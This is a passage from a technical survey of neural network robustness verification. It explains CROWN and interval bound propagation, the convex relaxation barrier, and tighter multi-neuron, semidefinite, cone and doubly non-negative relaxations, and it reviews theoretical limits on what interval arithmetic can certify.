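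With CROWN, every layer therefore needs its own backward pass through all the layers before it. For $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, the total computation grows in proportion to $L^2n^3$, compared with $Ln^2$ for IBP. The ranges also depend on $\varepsilon$, so a search for the largest certifiable radius has to recompute all of them at each radius it tries.

Errors in these ranges feed into later ones. Suppose the next layer of the example contains a neuron with pre-activation $\max(x_1,x_2)-1.2$. Its true maximum is $-0.2$, so the neuron is always inactive and outputs 0. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.3 on the pre-activation, so the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable and allow outputs up to 0.3. If the following layer multiplies this output by 10, the error becomes 3. Looser ranges also make the triangles taller. For example, doubling both $l$ and $u$ doubles the height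 $u|l|/(u-l)$, which further loosens the ranges in the next layer.

IBP accumulates errors even without unstable neurons. Consider a layer that maps $(s,t)$ to $\big((s+t)/\sqrt2,\ (s-t)/\sqrt2\big)$, and suppose that biases keep every neuron active. Apart from the biases, two consecutive layers of this kind return the original pair, but IBP multiplies the radius of each interval by $\sqrt2$ at every layer. After ten layers, its intervals are 32 times too wide. CROWN has no error here because it handles affine layers and stable neurons exactly.

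Wong and Kolter found a larger effect in a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. For one output and a radius of 0.05, the true range was $[1.81,1.85]$ and the triangle relaxation was close to it. The interval bounds were $[-11.68,13.47]$, about 600 times as wide as the true range. At larger radii, more neurons became unstable and the triangle relaxation also became much looser.

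### The dual program

Any feasible point of a dual program proves a bound, so a verifier can avoid solving the triangle program if it has a quick way to find good dual points. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass is enough. The derivation can proceed one neuron at a time. Suppose the objective contains the term $ay$ for an unstable neuron, and let $s=u/(u-l)$ be the slope of its chord. Give the constraints $y\ge0$, $y\ge v$ and $y\le s(v-l)$ the non-negative multipliers $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$, and add them to the objective:

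$$ay-\mu y-\tau(y-v)+\lambda\big(y-s(v-l)\big)=(a-\mu-\tau+\lambda)\,y+(\tau-s\lambda)\,v+s\lambda l.$$

By weak duality, minimising this expression without the three constraints gives a valid lower bound. Now $y$ can take any value. The minimum is therefore minus infinity unless the coefficient of $y$ is zero, which requires $\mu+\tau-\lambda=a$. Two cases satisfy this condition:

- If $a\ge0$, set $\lambda=0$ and divide $a$ between the two lower sides, with $\tau=\alpha a$ and $\mu=(1-\alpha)a$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. What remains is $a\cdot\alpha v$.
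- If $a<0$, set $\mu=\tau=0$ and $\lambda=-a$. What remains is $a\cdot s(v-l)$.

CROWN makes these two substitutions, using the lower line for a positive coefficient and the chord for a negative one. Other multipliers are feasible, including some with all three positive, but verification does not require them. At an optimum, a constraint has a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality, and the chord meets the lower sides only at the ends of the neuron's range.

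The remaining expression is linear in $v$, and $v$ is an affine function of the previous layer, so the same step applies there. Repeating this step back to the input gives exactly the recursion and final bound of the backward method. So CROWN's lower slopes are the free variables of the dual program, and the bound it computes is the dual objective.

The recursion closely resembles backpropagation. Both start at the output and multiply by the transposed weight matrices. Backpropagation multiplies by 1 at an active ReLU and by 0 at an inactive one, and the dual pass does the same at stable neurons. The two differ only at unstable neurons, where the dual pass multiplies by $\alpha$ or $s$. Wong and Kolter set $\alpha=s$, so the factor doesn't depend on the sign of $a$ and the whole pass is linear. This gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. Their method must still bound every hidden neuron, which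 takes a separate pass for each input coordinate and each unstable neuron. They identify this as the part of the method that scales worst.

In the example with margin $1.8-\max(x_1,x_2)=1.8-x_2-y$, the coefficient of $y$ is $-1$, so the certificate is the single multiplier $\lambda=1$. It gives

$$1.8-x_2-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)=1.3-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2\;\ge\;0.3.$$

Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the original problem, with the exact equation $y=\max(0,v)$, has the same optimal value as the dual of its relaxation, so it gives no better bound. With the neuron ranges fixed, the dual of the original problem minimises a linear function of $v$ and $y$ separately for each neuron, over the graph of its ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and the convex hull of the graph is the triangle used in the relaxation.

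### When optimised slopes beat the linear program

Linear programs have strong duality, so with the neuron ranges held fixed, the best slopes give the optimum of the triangle program. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, found that gradient steps on the slopes can nevertheless produce tighter bounds than the linear program. This is possible because the backward method also uses slopes to compute the range limits $l$ and $u$, so the gradient can adjust the slopes in earlier layers, which narrows the ranges and shrinks the triangles in later ones. A linear program has to treat $l$ and $u$ as constants, because the chord inequality is not linear if they are variables.

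Xu and colleagues illustrated this with a network for which the unoptimised slopes gave a much looser bound than the linear program built on the same ranges. After a few gradient steps, the backward bound became tighter than the linear program's. A new linear program built on the improved ranges was slightly tighter still. The gradient method is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, but it runs on graphics processors and was ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

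Narrowing a neuron's range gives a triangle that lies inside the old one, so the tightest ranges give the tightest final bound. Solving two linear programs for every neuron, layer by layer, finds the tightest ranges that triangles can provide. No choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program with these ranges, which still gives 1.5 in the example of the maximum.

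## How loose one-neuron relaxations are, and tighter alternatives

The triangle program is the tightest relaxation that relaxes each ReLU separately, but it can still be inexact, as the example of the maximum showed. On trained networks, the gap between its bound and the true optimum can be large. Later methods reduce this gap by adding constraints that link a neuron's output to its individual inputs or to other neurons.

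### The convex relaxation barrier

A verifier that relaxes each activation separately can solve the relaxed problem, solve its dual, or apply Lagrangian duality directly to the original non-convex problem. The previous section explained why the two duals give the same bound for ReLUs. Salman and colleagues also proved that the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as its dual, so all three options give the same bound if they use the same neuron ranges and the convex hull of each activation. The result also covers sigmoid and tanh units, and max pooling with non-overlapping windows.

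They call this common value the convex relaxation barrier. IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's dual method all give bounds at or below it. The barrier is highest when the neuron ranges are the tightest that the triangle relaxation can give. A better solver can raise a bound to the barrier, but exceeding it requires a relaxation with different constraints.

### The size of the gap

Before this work, it was unclear whether certificates were weak because the triangles were too loose or because the fast methods solved the triangle program badly. Salman and colleagues used their 22 years of processor time to find the exact optimum of the triangle program, so that they could distinguish between these explanations.

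They compared it with an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which gives each unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1 and searches over the combinations. The solver had a one-hour time limit, and when it ran out of time it gave a range instead of a single value. The table shows their bounds on robust error for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

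| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Robust error from the exact solver | Upper bound, best triangle program | Upper bound, Wong and Kolter's dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the relaxation | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the attack-trained network, most of the looseness comes from the triangle relaxation itself. Solving the triangle program exactly lowers the upper bound on robust error by about 10 percentage points. But at least another 27% of the test images are robust and still have no certificate, since the exact solver gives a bound of at most 34.37% on robust error.

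A second experiment estimated the smallest perturbation that fools each network, using ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the radius the triangle program could certify. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all the networks. A weak attack probably explains little of this gap, because in the first experiment PGD found errors on 15.86% of images for the attack-trained network, close to the 16.25% that the exact solver found.

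### Why training changes the gap

For the network trained on the relaxation at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap between the exact robust error and the bound is under 3 points. The gap is small because training on the relaxed bound directly penalises its slack. In the backward bound from the previous section, each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient $a$ adds slack of $|a|\,u|l|/(u-l)$. Gradient descent can reduce this by shrinking the coefficient or by moving the neuron's range away from zero. For example, a neuron with range $[-1,1]$ and coefficient $-2$ adds slack of 1. If training raises the bias by 0.9, the range becomes $[-0.1,1.9]$ and the slack falls to 0.19.

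Training on attacks has no such effect, because it evaluates the real network at particular inputs and does not use the triangles. A network can be robust at every training point and still have many unstable neurons with large coefficients. The exact solver's running times fit this explanation. It finished within the hour on the networks trained on the relaxation but often failed to finish on the others, which is what we would expect if the others had more unstable neurons to search over.

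A network with a tight bound can still be inaccurate. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the relaxation-trained network has an almost exact bound, but it misclassifies 39% of test images even without an attack. It compares better at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where the relaxation-trained network's exact robust error of 14.45% is below the lowest possible value for the attack-trained network. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not stop certified training, which can search for networks on which the relaxation is accurate. The barrier matters most when verifying a network that was not trained to be verifiable.

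### A constraint on all of a neuron's inputs

The triangle relates a neuron's output only to its pre-activation, a single weighted sum of its inputs. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead took the convex hull of the output together with the neuron's whole input vector. This relaxation still handles one neuron at a time, but it can be tighter than the barrier allows because it keeps information that the weighted sum discards.

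In the example of the maximum, $y=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and both inputs range over $[0,1]$. The triangle's upper side is $y\le\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)$. The new hull replaces it with two inequalities:

$$y\le x_1,\qquad y\le 1-x_2.$$

The second is the inequality from the previous section that lowers the upper bound on the maximum from 1.5 to the exact value of 1. We only need to check it at the four corners of the square, because a linear function that lies above a convex one at the corners does so on the whole square. At the corner $(1,0)$, $y$ and $1-x_2$ are both 1, and at the other three corners $y$ is 0 while $1-x_2$ is 0 or 1. The triangle's upper side is the average of the two new inequalities, so dropping it does not loosen the relaxation.

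For a neuron with many inputs, the inequalities come from a simple procedure. Set every input to the end of its range that makes the pre-activation largest. Then move inputs one at a time to the opposite end, until the next move would make the pre-activation negative. Let $I$ be the set of inputs moved so far, $h$ the input whose move would cross zero, and $\ell(I)\ge0$ the pre-activation just before that move. If $\check l_i$ is the end of input $i$'s range that makes the pre-activation smallest and $\check u_i$ is the other end, then

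$$y\;\le\;\sum_{i\in I} w_i(x_i-\check l_i)\;+\;\ell(I)\,\frac{x_h-\check l_h}{\check u_h-\check l_h}.$$

In the example, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the pre-activation from 1 to 0, and moving $x_1$ as well would make it negative. With $I=\{2\}$ and $h=1$, the formula gives $y\le-(x_2-1)+0=1-x_2$.

Different orders of moving the inputs can give different inequalities, and the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that a verifier doesn't need to list them all, because an algorithm can take a candidate solution and find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. The verifier solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves the program again. The improvement at a single neuron can be large, since at some inputs the triangle allows an output that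 exceeds the new limit by an amount proportional to the number of inputs.

### Constraints on several neurons

Even the exact convex hull of each neuron misses dependencies between neurons. Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$, and let $y_1=\max(0,x)$ and $y_2=\max(0,-x)$. The output $y_1-y_2-x$ is always zero, but the triangle relaxations allow $x=0$, $y_1=\tfrac12$ and $y_2=0$, which gives an output of $\tfrac12$. Each neuron has only one input, so taking its hull over the whole input vector gives the same triangle.

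The k-ReLU relaxation, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes the convex hull of the inputs and outputs of up to $k$ unstable neurons in the same layer. Each neuron's output is linear while it is active and while it is inactive, so the group's true values form at most $2^k$ polytopes, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. The verifier computes the hull of their union and adds its inequalities to the linear program. In the example, the outputs are $(0,-x)$ for negative $x$ and $(x,0)$ for positive $x$. Both pieces satisfy $y_1-y_2=x$, so the hull does too, and the relaxed output is exactly zero.

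*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) points out that multi-neuron constraints can be added to any method that works with bounds on pre-activations. PRIMA (2022) and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) also use multi-neuron relaxations.

Grouping unstable neurons does not help with the maximum, though, because the network in that example has only one. Mao and colleagues note that k-ReLU can reduce to the triangle in such cases, so they analyse a stronger relaxation, which takes the convex hull of $k$ outputs and all the inputs to the layer. This relaxation includes the constraint $y\le1-x_2$. Even this kind of relaxation cannot give exact bounds for every network, as the next section explains.

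Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared the methods on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST. The two fully connected networks below had no robust training, while the convolutional network was trained with DiffAI, a certified training method. The last row gives the number of images on which gradient attacks failed, which is an upper bound on the number any verifier could certify.

| Images certified | 6 layers of 100, $\varepsilon=0.026$ | 9 layers of 200, $\varepsilon=0.015$ | Convolutional, $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
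|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 652 |
| Triangle program | 201 | 307 | 743 |
| Backward method with whole-input inequalities | 279 | 392 | 691 |
| Linear program with whole-input inequalities | 429 | 528 | 771 |
| k-ReLU | 441 | 506 | 736 |
| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On the nine-layer network, the backward method with one new inequality per neuron certified more images than solving the triangle program exactly, and it took 57 seconds per image instead of 47 minutes. The k-ReLU figures come from earlier experiments by Singh and colleagues, so their running times are not directly comparable. With either kind of constraint, several hundred images remain undecided on the networks without robust training.

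### Semidefinite relaxation

A semidefinite relaxation relates all the neurons to one another at once. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge v,\qquad y(y-v)=0.$$

The equation forces $y$ to be either 0 or $v$, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. An input between $l$ and $u$ satisfies $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$, or equivalently $x^2\le(l+u)x-lu$. The verification problem now contains only linear terms and products of two variables.

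Put the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs into one long vector $z$, and let $P=zz^\top$. Every product is an entry of $P$, so each constraint is linear in $P$. For a neuron with $v=w\cdot x+b$, for example, the ReLU equation becomes

$$P_{yy}=\sum_i w_iP_{x_iy}+b\,P_{1y}.$$

A matrix whose first diagonal entry is 1 has the form $zz^\top$ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. The rank condition is the only non-convex part of the problem, and dropping it leaves a semidefinite program. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed this relaxation for ReLU networks in 2018.

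A geometric picture shows what the relaxation allows. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. The number 1 becomes a unit vector $\mathbf e$, each variable becomes a vector, and the variable's value is the component of that vector along $\mathbf e$. The rank is one when all the vectors lie along $\mathbf e$. As Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, describe it, the ReLU equation places $\mathbf y$ on the sphere that has $\mathbf v$ as a diameter. The largest possible value of $y$ is therefore

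$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf e+\|\mathbf v\|\big).$$

If $\mathbf v$ lies along $\mathbf e$, this equals $\max(0,v)$ and the relaxation is exact. If $\mathbf v$ has a component perpendicular to $\mathbf e$, its length exceeds $|v|$, and $y$ can exceed $\max(0,v)$.

For the maximum of two inputs in $[0,1]$, the input constraints are $\|\mathbf x_i\|^2\le\mathbf x_i\cdot\mathbf e$. The largest relaxed output is the maximum of

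$$\tfrac12(\mathbf x_1+\mathbf x_2)\cdot\mathbf e+\tfrac12\|\mathbf x_1-\mathbf x_2\|.$$

To find it, write $\mathbf x_i=\tfrac12(\mathbf e+\mathbf p_i)$. The input constraints then become the condition that $\mathbf p_1$ and $\mathbf p_2$ have length at most 1, and the expression becomes $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\big((\mathbf p_1+\mathbf p_2)\cdot\mathbf e+\|\mathbf p_1-\mathbf p_2\|\big)$. The squared lengths of $\mathbf p_1+\mathbf p_2$ and $\mathbf p_1-\mathbf p_2$ add up to at most 4, so the sum in brackets is at most $2\sqrt2$. The upper bound is therefore $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt2)\approx1.21$, compared with 1.5 for the triangle and a true value of 1. At the corner $(1,1)$, where the triangle allowed $y=\tfrac12$, the input constraints rule out any component perpendicular to $\mathbf e$, so $y$ must be 0.

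The semidefinite relaxation is not always tighter than the triangle. For one neuron with $v=x$ and range $[l,u]$, the formula above allows $y$ up to $\tfrac12\sqrt{u|l|}$ at $v=0$, while the triangle's height there is $u|l|/(u-l)$. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, both are 0.5. With $l=-0.1$ and $u=1$, the semidefinite limit is 0.16 and the triangle's is 0.09. To get the better of the two, a verifier has to add the triangle's upper side to the semidefinite program, which is easy because it is linear.

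### When the semidefinite relaxation is exact, and what it costs

The relaxation is exact if and only if one of its optimal solutions has rank one. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) derives conditions that guarantee this for a network with a single neuron and for some networks with one hidden layer. For a box of inputs, its argument requires a diagonal weight matrix, so that each neuron depends on only one input. Real networks do not have this structure, and Ma and Sojoudi note that the relaxation is generally inexact even with one hidden layer. They shrink the gap by dividing the dropped non-convex constraint into cases and relaxing each separately, which takes more computation as the number of cases grows.

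The main drawback is the size of the matrix. A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons needs a matrix with more than 800,000 distinct entries, whereas the triangle program has about two thousand variables. The running time of standard solvers grows at least with the cube of the matrix's dimension, and even specialised solvers become impractical beyond about ten thousand neurons.

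Depth also makes semidefinite relaxations harder to solve reliably. Solvers for semidefinite programs are reliable when some feasible matrix $X$ is positive definite, that is, when $v^\top Xv > 0$ for every non-zero $v$. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that such matrices tend to disappear as networks get deeper. They tested for such matrices on very small MNIST networks, with 5 by 5 pixel images and 20 neurons per layer, using 512-bit arithmetic. The solver completed the test on 98% of instances with eight layers, 18% with ten and none with sixteen. Changing the formulation let them solve 88% of the problems that existing methods could not. They also found that the bounds on each neuron's output that earlier work routinely included made the difficulty worse.

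### Second-order cone relaxations

A compromise is to represent only some of the products. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep the triangles and add at most 32 products per hidden layer, mainly those involving unstable neurons with wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin. Each product $xy$ gets its own variable $\eta$, and multiplying pairs of range constraints gives linear limits on $\eta$. For example, $x\ge l$ and $y\ge0$ imply $(x-l)y\ge0$, so $\eta\ge ly$.

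They then replace the condition on the whole matrix by conditions on two-by-two blocks. If $\xi$ and $\zeta$ stand for $x^2$ and $y^2$, the block is positive semidefinite when both are non-negative and

$$\eta^2\le\xi\zeta.$$

This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a large semidefinite one. Adding more products never loosens the bound, so the user can choose how much time to spend tightening it.

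Maleki and colleagues compared the three kinds of relaxation on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\varepsilon=0.1$. PGD showed that no verifier could certify more than 90% of the images.

| Relaxation | Certified accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 minutes |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 329 minutes |

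The semidefinite relaxation comes close to the limit but takes about a thousand times as long as the cone method. The comparison favours the semidefinite relaxation because the network was trained with a regulariser based on a semidefinite bound, and for the reason given above, such training makes a network easier to certify with the relaxation it uses. The linear figure also comes from Wong and Kolter's method, and solving the triangle program exactly might certify somewhat more.

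The cone method also outperforms the linear one without that training. On a network with two hidden layers and ordinary training, the linear method certified no images at $\varepsilon=0.04$, while the cone method still certified 60% at $\varepsilon=0.10$. Networks from certified training leave less room for improvement. For an MNIST network trained at $\varepsilon=0.1$ with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines CROWN and interval bounds, the cone method certified 94.33% of images. The α,β-CROWN verifier, which also uses branch-and-bound, certified 93.67%. PGD attacks showed that no method could certify more than 94.67%.

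A verifier can also save time by using the slow relaxation only where it is needed. For each rival class, Maleki and colleagues tried the linear relaxation first, then the cone relaxation, and solved a semidefinite program only if the class was still undecided. This certified the same 86.15% of images at 71 minutes per image, or 45 with a faster semidefinite stage, which is still far too slow for a whole test set on an ordinary computer.

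### Non-negative products

The semidefinite relaxation does not require the product of two non-negative numbers to be non-negative. In its best solution for the maximum, both inputs are about 0.85 and $y$ is about 0.35. The matrix entries then give $(1-x_1)y$ a value of about $-0.07$, although neither factor can be negative.

A doubly non-negative relaxation adds this missing condition. It writes each ReLU with the two non-negative quantities $y$ and $y-v$, adds a non-negative slack for each inequality, and requires every entry of the matrix of their products to be non-negative. This makes the earlier example with two neurons exact. Let $t=y_1-y_2-x$ be the output, which the triangles and the plain semidefinite relaxation both allow to reach $\tfrac12$. It can be written as $y_1-(y_2+x)$ or as $(y_1-x)-y_2$. Multiplying the two forms gives

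$$t^2=y_1(y_1-x)+y_2(y_2+x)-y_1y_2-(y_1-x)(y_2+x).$$

The first two terms are zero by the ReLU equations. The last two terms subtract non-negative products, so $t^2\le0$ and $t$ must be zero. The same argument works for the relaxed matrix, because the identity is linear in the matrix entries and, in a positive semidefinite matrix, the value representing $t^2$ is at least the square of the value representing $t$.

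Brown and colleagues showed in 2022 that the relaxation becomes exact for every ReLU network if the matrix is also required to be completely positive, which means that it equals $BB^\top$ for some matrix $B$ with no negative entries. The resulting problem is convex but still hard to solve, since even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation is a tractable approximation to it.

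In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) made the doubly non-negative relaxation faster by writing the matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y has only two columns. This greatly reduces the number of variables but makes the problem non-convex. A solver may stop at a local minimum above the global minimum, whose value would not be a safe lower bound on the margin. They therefore search for dual multipliers that prove the solution globally optimal for the convex relaxation. A search is needed because many sets of multipliers fit the same solution and only some provide a proof. In tests on 100 ReLU networks small enough for an exact solver, the bound equalled the exact value in 95% of cases, and the running time grew roughly linearly with network size.

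### Tighter bounds for $\ell_2$ attacks

Backward linear methods are especially loose for $\ell_2$ attacks. They bound each neuron's range separately, so their linear bounds on a layer must hold on a whole box even if the true set of pre-activations is a ball. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

SDP-CROWN, from Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that only have to hold on the ball. Suppose $x$ lies within $\rho$ of zero. For any vector of slopes $g$,

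$$c\cdot\max(0,x)\;\ge\;g\cdot x-\rho\,\big\|\min(c-g,\,g,\,0)\big\|_2,$$

where the minimum applies to each coordinate. This is the best possible constant for a given $g$. CROWN's bound has the $\ell_1$ norm in place of the $\ell_2$ norm, which can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as large. For example, the largest value of $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ on the unit disc is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. With a slope of $\tfrac12$ for each neuron, CROWN gives an upper bound of 1.71, while SDP-CROWN gives exactly $\sqrt2$.

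SDP-CROWN adds one parameter per layer to α-CROWN and does not need a large matrix. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, it certified 63.5% of 200 images at radius 8/255, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN. PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 72.5%. A full semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter where it is feasible. On a small MNIST network, the full relaxation certified 53% of images, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN and 9% for the triangle program, but it took about 20 minutes per image instead of a few seconds.

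All of these networks had been retrained to have small Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the output can change with the input. The retraining matters because SDP-CROWN encloses the pre-activations of each layer in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, but a weight matrix usually tilts and stretches the set it acts on. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,0.9)$ and $(0.9,1)$ maps the unit disc to an ellipse that reaches 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. SDP-CROWN replaces this ellipse with a disc of radius 1.9, which is 19 times too wide in the narrow direction.

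In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted shape by recording it as the image of the previous layer's set under the weight matrix. An exact treatment would require a large semidefinite constraint at every layer. They replace this constraint with a stricter condition that is easier to check, based on the fact that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They also let the optimiser choose the slopes $g$ freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

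On five networks without small Lipschitz constants, the new method certified between 17 and 57.5 percentage points more images than the original SDP-CROWN. The largest gain was on an attack-trained MNIST network at radius 0.25, where certified accuracy rose from 33% to 90.5%; PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 98.5%. On an attack-trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 32/255, it rose from 9% to 39.5%, with an upper bound of 63.5%. The new method took about 25 seconds per image on that network, three times as long as SDP-CROWN.

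## Which functions a relaxation can certify exactly

Many different networks compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact on one of them and loose on another. Take the function that is 1 for negative $x$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x=1$ and stays there. If $\rho(v)=\max(0,v)$ stands for the ReLU, two networks that compute it are

$$\rho(1-x)-\rho(-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho\big(1-\rho(x)\big).$$

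For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, IBP bounds the first network by subtracting the interval $[0,1]$ from $[0,2]$, which gives $[-1,2]$. For the second network it gives the exact range, $[0,1]$. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses a similar pair of networks for this function to show that representing a function is easier than representing it in a form that IBP can certify.

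This raises three questions. The first is whether a relaxation is exact on a given network, which the last two sections dealt with. The second is whether at least one network that computes a given function has exact bounds. The third is whether, if none does, at least one has bounds that are wrong by only a small amount.

Which functions a relaxation can certify exactly also depends on which inputs the bounds must cover. In their 2023 work on expressivity, Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if its bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. This requirement is natural because a verifier has to bound the network on a different box for each test image and radius.

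### Any continuous function, to within a small error

The answer to the third question is yes, even for IBP. By the 2019 theorem, for any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region and any $\delta>0$, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within $\delta$ of the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on every box in the region. The result also holds for tighter relaxations.

The proof cuts $f$ into thin horizontal slices, and the absolute value on $[-1,1]$ shows why this works. The usual network for it is $\rho(x)+\rho(-x)$. On $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$, IBP lets both terms reach $\tfrac12$ at once and gives an upper bound of 1, twice the true maximum. A network with $N$ slices is

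$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\min\Big(\tfrac1N,\;\rho\big(x-\tfrac kN\big)+\rho\big(-x-\tfrac kN\big)\Big).$$

Since $\min(a,s)=a-\rho(a-s)$, this is a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Each term is the slice of $|x|$ between heights $k/N$ and $(k+1)/N$, so the sum is exactly $|x|$. IBP still adds the contributions from positive and negative $x$ as if both could occur at once, but the minimum caps each slice at $1/N$. Slices below the true maximum of $|x|$ do reach $1/N$, and slices above it are zero, so only the slice containing the maximum can be overestimated, by at most $1/(2N)$.

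Adding the intervals of different slices loses no precision, because the slices all grow with $|x|$ and so reach their maximum at the same input.

| Network for the absolute value | IBP upper bound on $[-1,1]$ | on $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$ | on $[-\tfrac14,\tfrac14]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 slice | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 slices | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 slices | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
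| True maximum | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

For a general function of several inputs, the 2019 construction builds each slice from bumps on a grid. A bump is a small network that equals 1 on one box of the grid and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. The network for a slice adds the bumps for all grid boxes on which $f$ lies above the slice, then clips the sum at 1. If $f$ is far enough above the slice on some input box, that box fits inside a grid box that has a bump. IBP then gives exactly 1 for this bump, and the others cannot be negative, so the clipped sum is exactly 1.

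The construction is too large to be practical for images, because a grid with 11 points along each axis has 55 intervals per axis and therefore $55^m$ boxes in $m$ dimensions.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, and asked whether a more efficient construction could exist. Suppose a fast method could turn any network with outputs between 0 and 1 into one whose interval bounds are within $\delta$ of the original's range. Running IBP on the new network would then estimate that range quickly. Estimating the range to within $\delta$ is trivial if $\delta\ge\tfrac12$, because $\tfrac12$ is always close enough. For any smaller $\delta$, they proved that it is strictly harder than NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP.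 Converting a robust network into a provably robust one is therefore hard in the worst case, even though the provably robust one exists.

### No exact interval bounds for the absolute value

Every sliced network computes the absolute value exactly, but each has intervals on which its IBP bound is loose. With $N$ slices, for example, the upper bound on $[-\tfrac1{2N},\tfrac1{2N}]$ is $1/N$, twice the true maximum. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that no ReLU network avoids this problem.

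Their theorem concerns functions that take the same value twice. If a ReLU network of one input has the same output $c$ at $-t$ and $t$, then its IBP bounds on some interval $[a,b]$ with $-t<a\le b<t$ include $c$. For the absolute value, $c=t$, but $|x|$ is below $t$ everywhere on $[a,b]$, so the upper bound is too high. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily small, every ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has inexact IBP bounds on arbitrarily small intervals near zero.

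The usual network, $\rho(x)+\rho(-x)$, illustrates the proof. Its two terms are $(0,1)$ at $x=-1$ and $(1,0)$ at $x=1$. The midpoint of these pairs, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, also sums to 1. The network never produces this pair, but IBP treats the two terms as independent and so allows it on any input interval containing both $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. IBP's upper bound therefore reaches 1 on an interval half as long as the original. Mirman and colleagues extend the argument to every ReLU network by induction on its operations.

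The theorem applies to classifying three training points on a line, with a positive label at 0 and negative labels at $-2$ and 2. A classifier can be robust at all three points for every radius below 1, and by continuity its score must then be zero at $-1$ and 1. By the theorem, the IBP bounds include zero on some interval strictly between $-1$ and 1. So for any such classifier, IBP fails to certify the point 0 at some radius below 1, although the classifier is robust at that radius.

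This is consistent with the approximation theorem because, although certification fails for each network at some radius below 1, that radius depends on the network and can be as close to 1 as we like. For example, the function $1-|x|$ has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 0.01 within 0.99 of each training point. IBP can therefore certify a network that approximates this function with $\delta=0.005$ for radius 0.99 at all three points.

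A second result in the same work is more restrictive, because the lost radius does not shrink to zero. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output each point's label, 1 or $-1$. Mirman and colleagues proved that with a single hidden layer, IBP cannot certify all the points at radius $\alpha$ if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ of them. For example, it cannot certify all of nine points at radius $\tfrac12$, although a network with one hidden layer can be robust at every radius below 1. The approximation theorem shows that deeper networks avoid this limit.

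### Functions of one input

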